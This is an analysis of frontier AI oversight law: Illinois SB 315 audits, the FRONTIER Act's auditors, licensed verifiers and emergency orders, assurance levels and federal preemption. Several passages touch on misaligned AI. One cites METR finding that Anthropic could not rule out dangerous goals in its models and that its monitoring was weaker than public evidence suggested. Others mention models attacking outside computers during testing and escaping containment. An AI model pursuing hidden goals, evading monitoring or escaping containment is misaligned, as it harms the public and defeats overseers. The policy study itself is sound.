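Anthropic and OpenAI both accept a larger role for outsiders, though their proposals do not bind them. Anthropic writes that third parties should ideally decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are adequate. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for harmonised frameworks and for public institutions that can evaluate models before release.

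Dividing the task seems most workable. Legislators would define the harm and how much risk of it is tolerable, and standards bodies would write the tests. Developers would propose ability thresholds for their own models and show how these keep the risk within the legal limit. They could always choose stricter thresholds, as they could under Anterola and colleagues' common minimum. Developers could at least attempt to show that their thresholds meet the legal limit for cyber attacks now, but they could not do so for biological weapons. Legislators or a regulator would therefore have to choose the threshold for biological weapons directly and defend it as a judgement.

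## What audits and reviews the thresholds trigger

Once a developer or product meets a legal threshold, a review can answer three different questions:

1. Does the developer follow its own safety framework?
2. Are the framework and the safeguards good enough?
3. May this system be released?

Suppose a developer's framework promises to spend two days testing whether each new model can help make a nerve agent. A compliance auditor who finds records of two days of testing for every model would report that the developer kept its promise. An adequacy assessor might object that two days is far too short to find much. Neither finding would block a model's release unless the law made release depend on it.

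In medical device review, a notified body or the FDA checks whether a product meets requirements that its maker did not write, and the maker cannot sell it until it passes. No frontier AI law in the EU or the United States works this way.

| Regime | Status in early December 2026 | Does the developer follow its framework? | Is it good enough? | Approval before release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU device law, class IIa and above | In force | Checked against the law instead | Notified body decides | Certificate required |
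| FDA clearance or approval | In force | Checked against the law instead | FDA decides | Yes |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | In force | No outside audit | Outside model tests under the voluntary Code | No |
| California SB 53, New York RAISE Act | California in force; New York from January 2027 | No outside audit | No outside assessment | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | From January 2027, audits from 2028 | Yearly audit | No outside assessment | No |
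| FRONTIER Act, July version | Bill, not law | Yearly audit of large developers | Licensed verifier for very large developers | No, but emergency orders possible |

No state or federal law yet requires a frontier developer to undergo an outside audit. Federal reviews are also voluntary, according to Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026).

### Illinois's yearly audit

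Illinois was the first state to require independent safety audits of frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Under the engrossed text, large developers must be audited every year, starting no earlier than 1 January 2028.

Law firms give different dates for when the act takes effect. Cooley dates the whole act to 1 January 2028, while WSGR Data Advisor, another firm's blog, says it takes effect in two waves, with most provisions starting on 1 January 2027. The second account fits the act's text better, so developers will have to report serious incidents a year before audits begin.

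Sources also disagree about what the auditor checks. Carahsoft, a company that sells technology to governments, describes an audit of compliance with the developer's own framework, while Cooley describes an audit of compliance with the act. The two overlap because the act requires developers to follow their frameworks, but an audit against the act would also cover whether the developer reported incidents on time and published its reports on new models. Under either description, the auditor does not judge whether the framework is strict enough.

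The auditor also examines internal controls, describes material deviations and recommends improvements. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the report to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general.

According to Carahsoft, the penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Only the attorney general can enforce them. For a company just above the $500 million revenue threshold, the first fine would be at most 0.2% of annual revenue, and for the market leaders it would be far less.

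Bad publicity and lawsuits may worry developers more. Cooley warns that audit reports could become "roadmaps for regulators" and evidence in court, and advises companies to consider the role of legal privilege. That is sensible advice for a client, but it shows a weakness of public audits. A developer that expects its documents to be used against it has a reason to leave out frank criticism, which leaves the auditor with less information.

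The developer also chooses and pays the auditor. Illinois bars each from having a financial interest in the other, but an auditor that hopes for next year's contract still has a reason to be lenient. The pressure is greater in a small market, where an auditor with two frontier clients of equal size would lose half its income from this work if one left. The state could weaken this incentive by assigning auditors to developers, or by collecting a fee from developers and paying the auditors itself.

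### The FRONTIER Act's three tiers

The July version of the FRONTIER Act, the text from the U.S. House of Representatives, adds duties at each tier, and companies in the higher tiers keep the duties of the lower ones:

- **Frontier developers** must publish a report on each new or substantially modified model by the time they deploy it, and must report critical safety incidents. They need no outside review.
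- **Large frontier developers** must also publish a safety framework, register with the Commerce Department and have a third party audit their compliance every year.
- **Very large frontier developers** must also retain a licensed independent verification organisation, which judges whether their precautions are adequate.

The first compliance audit would be due a year after the bill became law, or 90 days after a developer qualified as large if that was later. The auditor could see unredacted documents, question staff and inspect systems. To protect secrets, the developer could require the auditor to work on site and could restrict note-taking and copying. As in Illinois, the developer would have 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted report.

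The bill addresses two weaknesses of the Illinois law. It forbids making the auditor's fee depend on the result. It also requires a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, to set minimum requirements for frameworks within 180 days, so a developer could not pass its audit by following an almost empty document. These requirements would achieve little if, for example, they made every framework include a threshold for biological weapons but let the developer set that threshold wherever it liked.

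### Licensed verifiers

The verifier's work is continuous. An organisation that wants a licence must show that it is independent of the AI industry and submit a plan of the methods it will use. Its assessments then follow a cycle:

1. At least every six months, the verifier sends a report to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time. It identifies weaknesses and recommends corrections.
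2. Within 14 days, the developer tells the verifier what it has done or intends to do.
3. Within another seven days, the verifier gives a signed opinion on whether that is enough.
4. Within 30 days of the original report, the developer sends the main findings and the opinion to the Under Secretary. It must also publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

A developer that denied access, failed to respond or misled the government could be fined up to $1 million a day for each violation. But the bill does not expressly require developers to carry out the verifier's corrections. The Under Secretary must write rules on "circumstances mandating corrective action", which could add that requirement, though the phrase might refer only to failings by the verifiers.

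Verifiers, like auditors, would be paid by the companies they assess. But the Under Secretary must revoke a verifier's licence if a model it verified turns out to have inadequate safeguards, unless the verifier had identified the problem and recommended adequate corrections that the developer failed to make. This gives verifiers a reason to be strict and to report a weakness even when they are unsure about it.

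Lawsuits would be a much smaller threat to a licensed verifier. After a catastrophe, victims could sue it only over a death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, and they would need clear and convincing evidence. Without some protection, most organisations might refuse the work, since one claim after a mass-casualty attack could bankrupt them. But the immunity also covers gross carelessness short of wilful misconduct. A cap on damages, or compulsory insurance, would give verifiers more reason to be careful.

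Finding enough verifiers may be harder than keeping them honest. The duty to retain one begins a year after the Under Secretary first licenses an organisation with capacity to take on a client, or later for companies that become very large after that. The duty never begins if no organisation qualifies, but one small organisation with room for a single client is enough to start the one-year period for every very large developer.

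The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) raised a related objection to a different proposal that also relied on private assessors. It pointed out that the assessors would have to start from scratch, and that with only about five frontier laboratories, a government-run assessment could be faster and more independent. If each laboratory needed two reports a year, the market would total ten reports, which is very little business to support several competing organisations. A government team would not depend on developers' fees, though it would have to hire from the same small group of experts, usually at lower salaries.

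### When benefits outweigh catastrophic risk

The verifier's standard is "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as precautions good enough to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both.

Take the invented frontier model with a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of contributing to 10,000 deaths. Suppose that the verifier values each life at $10 million and the model's benefits at $30 billion a year. The catastrophe would then cost $100 billion, and the expected loss is:

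1/1,000 × $100 billion = $100 million a year

The benefits are 300 times as large as the expected loss, so the model passes easily. Few people would accept a 29% yearly chance of catastrophe, but the model would still pass at that level because the expected loss, $29 billion, would be less than the benefits.

The test also gives the developer of a very useful model little reason to make it safer. If a filter cost $1 million a year and halved the risk, it would prevent an expected loss of $50 million, but the model would pass without it. Under the principle that Britain's HSE applies to industrial sites, the developer would have to install the filter because its cost is small compared with the reduction in risk.

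The people who benefit may also differ from those at risk. When the FDA weighs a device's benefits against its dangers, both mostly affect the same patients. A frontier model benefits its users and owners, but a bioweapon built with its help could kill people who have never used the model. The bill does not specify whose benefits count, or whether a developer's profits do, so two licensed verifiers could reach opposite conclusions about the same model without either making a mistake.

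The Under Secretary could reduce these problems through the minimum requirements for assessments. These requirements could set common values for benefits and losses, and mandate any safeguard whose cost is modest compared with the risk it removes. An upper limit on risk that applies regardless of the benefits would probably need a change to the bill.

### Referral and emergency orders

An inadequate score does not stop a release by itself. If the verifier concludes that the model's safeguards fall short in a way that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the case to the Secretary of Commerce as soon as practicable, and within 72 hours at most.

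The Secretary could then issue a provisional order suspending or restricting the model's development, release or internal use. The Secretary would normally give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but could skip this step if the danger was too imminent. The Secretary could also act without a referral.

A provisional order lasts at most 45 days. The developer has ten days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary must decide the case within 30 days of receiving the request. If both use all their time, the decision comes on day 40 and the Secretary has five days left to issue a final order. If the Secretary doesn't issue a final order before the provisional one expires, the restrictions lapse, and the Secretary cannot repeat them on the same facts.

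A final order needs a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk and lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it for up to 90 days at a time, but each renewal needs a new finding. The developer can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington. Until a final order is issued, it can bring only constitutional claims against a provisional one. A violation could cost up to $10 million a day, and anyone who wilfully violates an order could go to prison for up to ten years.

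These time limits protect companies from a Secretary who wants to punish a critic or help a competitor. They also work well for dangers that the developer can fix quickly, such as a broken filter. They work poorly for open models, because an order can forbid a developer from distributing a model's files but cannot delete the copies people have already downloaded.

Under the FRONTIER Act, developers would therefore face ongoing assessment but would not normally need approval to release a model. A developer could release a new model the day after its verifier's six-monthly report, and the only report it would need on that model would be its own. The Secretary could use the emergency power to block a release, but only if the Secretary learned of an imminent danger before the release.

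The bill has six sponsors, three from each party, and went to two House committees the day it was introduced, according to LegiScan. Kelley (2026) reported in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* that one sponsor, Suhas Subramanyam, was pushing in August for a committee to consider amendments in September and, after the Hugging Face incident, wanted to add rules on containing models. Trahan outlined a revised version in November. The bill had not become law by early December, and the revision could change any of the details above.

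### Other proposals

The FRONTIER Act began as part of a larger bill, as Baeza Garcia (2026) explained in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. Obernolte and Trahan published a discussion draft of that bill, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), in June. It defined a single "audit and assessment", in which a licensed verifier would check a developer's compliance and judge the adequacy of its framework. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, split these tasks. Splitting them makes sense while verifiers are scarce, since an ordinary auditor can check compliance without a licence. However, it also means that nobody has to judge the framework of a large developer that doesn't qualify as very large.

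Three other proposals in Congress, none of which is law, focus on the period before release. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would require developers to take part in a federal testing programme before they deploy an advanced system, but it sets no score that a model must reach. Schiff's MONITOR Act would go further by requiring approval, and the SAFE AI Act draft would place government evaluators inside the companies.

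Compulsory testing can be weaker than it sounds. The proposal that the Institute for Security and Technology examined would require the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, to evaluate a model before its release. CAISI could not block the release, and the developer could go ahead if CAISI missed a deadline. The institute concluded that the requirement would be only as strong as CAISI's capacity. An agency with enough staff for three evaluations a year would let the fourth model through untested. Without the deadline, a useful model could wait for months because the agency is short of staff.

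Anthropic's own draft bill gave the government less power than the FRONTIER Act does. Politico published the confidential draft on 16 October 2026, after the company circulated it in Congress. As The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary acts first and a court reviews the final order later. Requiring a court to decide first protects better against abuse of the power, but the danger continues while the judge considers technical evidence. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill before Congress, and Anthropic said it would rewrite the part that overrides state laws.

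### How much confidence an audit can give

A law can require an adequacy assessment without ensuring that it is thorough. To address this, Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels in their January 2026 paper, which grade an audit by how much confidence it justifies.

At Level 1, auditors examine particular systems for a limited time and rely heavily on information that the company supplies. This is close to the best outside testing of recent years. At Level 2, they see more non-public information and examine the company's wider practices, so they rely less on its claims. Brundage and colleagues recommend Level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. Levels 3 and 4 would provide much stronger assurance. At Level 4, verification would be continuous and could withstand deliberate deception by the company, so rival governments could rely on it in a treaty.

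The levels are separate from the three questions. Two auditors can both ask whether a developer screened every biology request as promised. If one reads the developer's summary and the other checks a random sample of the server logs, only the second would notice that the filter had been off for a week. The FRONTIER Act gives verifiers the access that Level 2 requires, but neither it nor Illinois's law specifies a level, so a verifier's signed opinion could rest on much weaker evidence than the public would assume.

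On 20 October 2026, METR published *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which shows how much outside experts can currently assess. In the section METR reviewed, Anthropic claimed that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low as of July.

METR's best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm. METR gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. That conclusion will not last long, since a more capable model would remove the main reason for it.

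The reviewers could not establish that the models were free of dangerous goals. They called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk, so a clean result from those methods provides little reassurance.

Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. This supports the argument by Brundage and colleagues that publishing more information cannot replace an auditor with access to confidential material. It also shows that outside review can produce unwelcome findings even when no law requires it, though a company less willing to hear them could have refused access.

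A licensed verifier would find it hard to reach a verdict under the FRONTIER Act from METR's findings. The best guess that risk is low supports a pass, but the verifier would have to report the doubts about detection as a material weakness. The bill requires an opinion on whether safeguards are adequate "to ensure" acceptable mitigation, and a best guess does not meet that standard. Congress could let verifiers state how confident they are and require the developer to act more cautiously when confidence is low.

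### Changes between reviews

METR's review appeared about three months after the date of the claim it examined. A delay like that would matter little for a product that hardly changes, such as a lift. But if a frontier developer released a new model every two months, a yearly compliance audit would cover six models, and the earliest might no longer be on sale.

A compliance audit tests whether the company keeps its promises, so an old one can still be useful. An adequacy assessment goes out of date faster, because safeguards that were enough for one model may fail when its successor can get around them or when the developer gives the same model new tools.

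Under the FRONTIER Act, a verifier must file an extra report within seven days of concluding that new information or capabilities invalidate an earlier finding. The developer then has another seven days to describe its response. The Under Secretary can also order an assessment at any time, for example after a critical safety incident. But the verifier may need weeks to notice a change and test it before its seven days begin. The bill would work better if developers had to tell their verifiers about each substantial modification in advance.

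### Use inside the company before release

Review at release comes too late for some dangers. Before release, a developer may use a new model internally for months to write code or run experiments. A model can also attack outside computers while still in testing, as the Hugging Face incident showed.

The American texts cover internal use more fully than the EU AI Act does. Under the Illinois law, a safety framework must address the risks of internal use, according to the official summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Cooley adds that large developers must review their risk assessments and safeguards before significant internal use, and must send the state a summary of the risks, normally every three months. The FRONTIER Act imposes a similar reporting duty and extends the verifier's assessments and the Secretary's emergency orders to internal use.

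None of this requires an outsider to examine a model before employees start using it. A quarterly summary could reach officials after the model has escaped. But a developer may train dozens of experimental models that it soon discards, and a full review of each would waste scarce expertise. A more practical rule would apply when a developer first gives a model the means to do damage, such as internet access or permission to change the company's code. The verifier could check containment at that point without judging the finished product.

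### Federal override of state law

The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new substantive duties on AI developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits or incident reports. States could still regulate the organisations that use AI, protect children and apply general laws such as those on fraud. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the kind of law the clause targets. However, a state could argue that a law passed before the federal act is not "new".

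The case for a single national rule is reasonable. A developer trains one model for the whole country, and slightly different audits in ten states would mostly produce extra paperwork. A federal verifier could also work with classified information about weapons. State attorneys general could still choose to receive the reports and sue developers that broke the federal rules.

Critics care most about what states would lose in exchange. In July, Bullock (2026) argued in *Congress Should Do Something* that the June draft was the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but harmful overall because it overrode so many state laws. After seven weeks of feedback on the draft, the sponsors narrowed the override in the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced on 23 July. Capitol Releases then quoted Bullock calling it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced", although Bullock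 still saw flaws in it.

However, the July bill's narrower override has no end date. The June draft would have suspended state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). If the federal rules proved too weak, states could not replace them without another act of Congress.

Some companies would not have to undergo any audit. The hypothetical thrifty software company, for example, counts as large in Illinois but falls below both federal financial tiers. Once the override applied, Illinois could no longer require it to have an audit, and the federal government would not.

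The bill also leaves a gap between state and federal duties. If it became law on 1 March 2027, the override would presumably apply at once, because it has no separate starting date. If the courts accepted the sponsors' reading, California could then no longer enforce its rules on safety frameworks. Large developers would not need a federal framework or compliance audit until 1 March 2028, and the licensed verifiers would probably start later than that. Congress could close the gap by keeping each state duty in force until the matching federal one begins.
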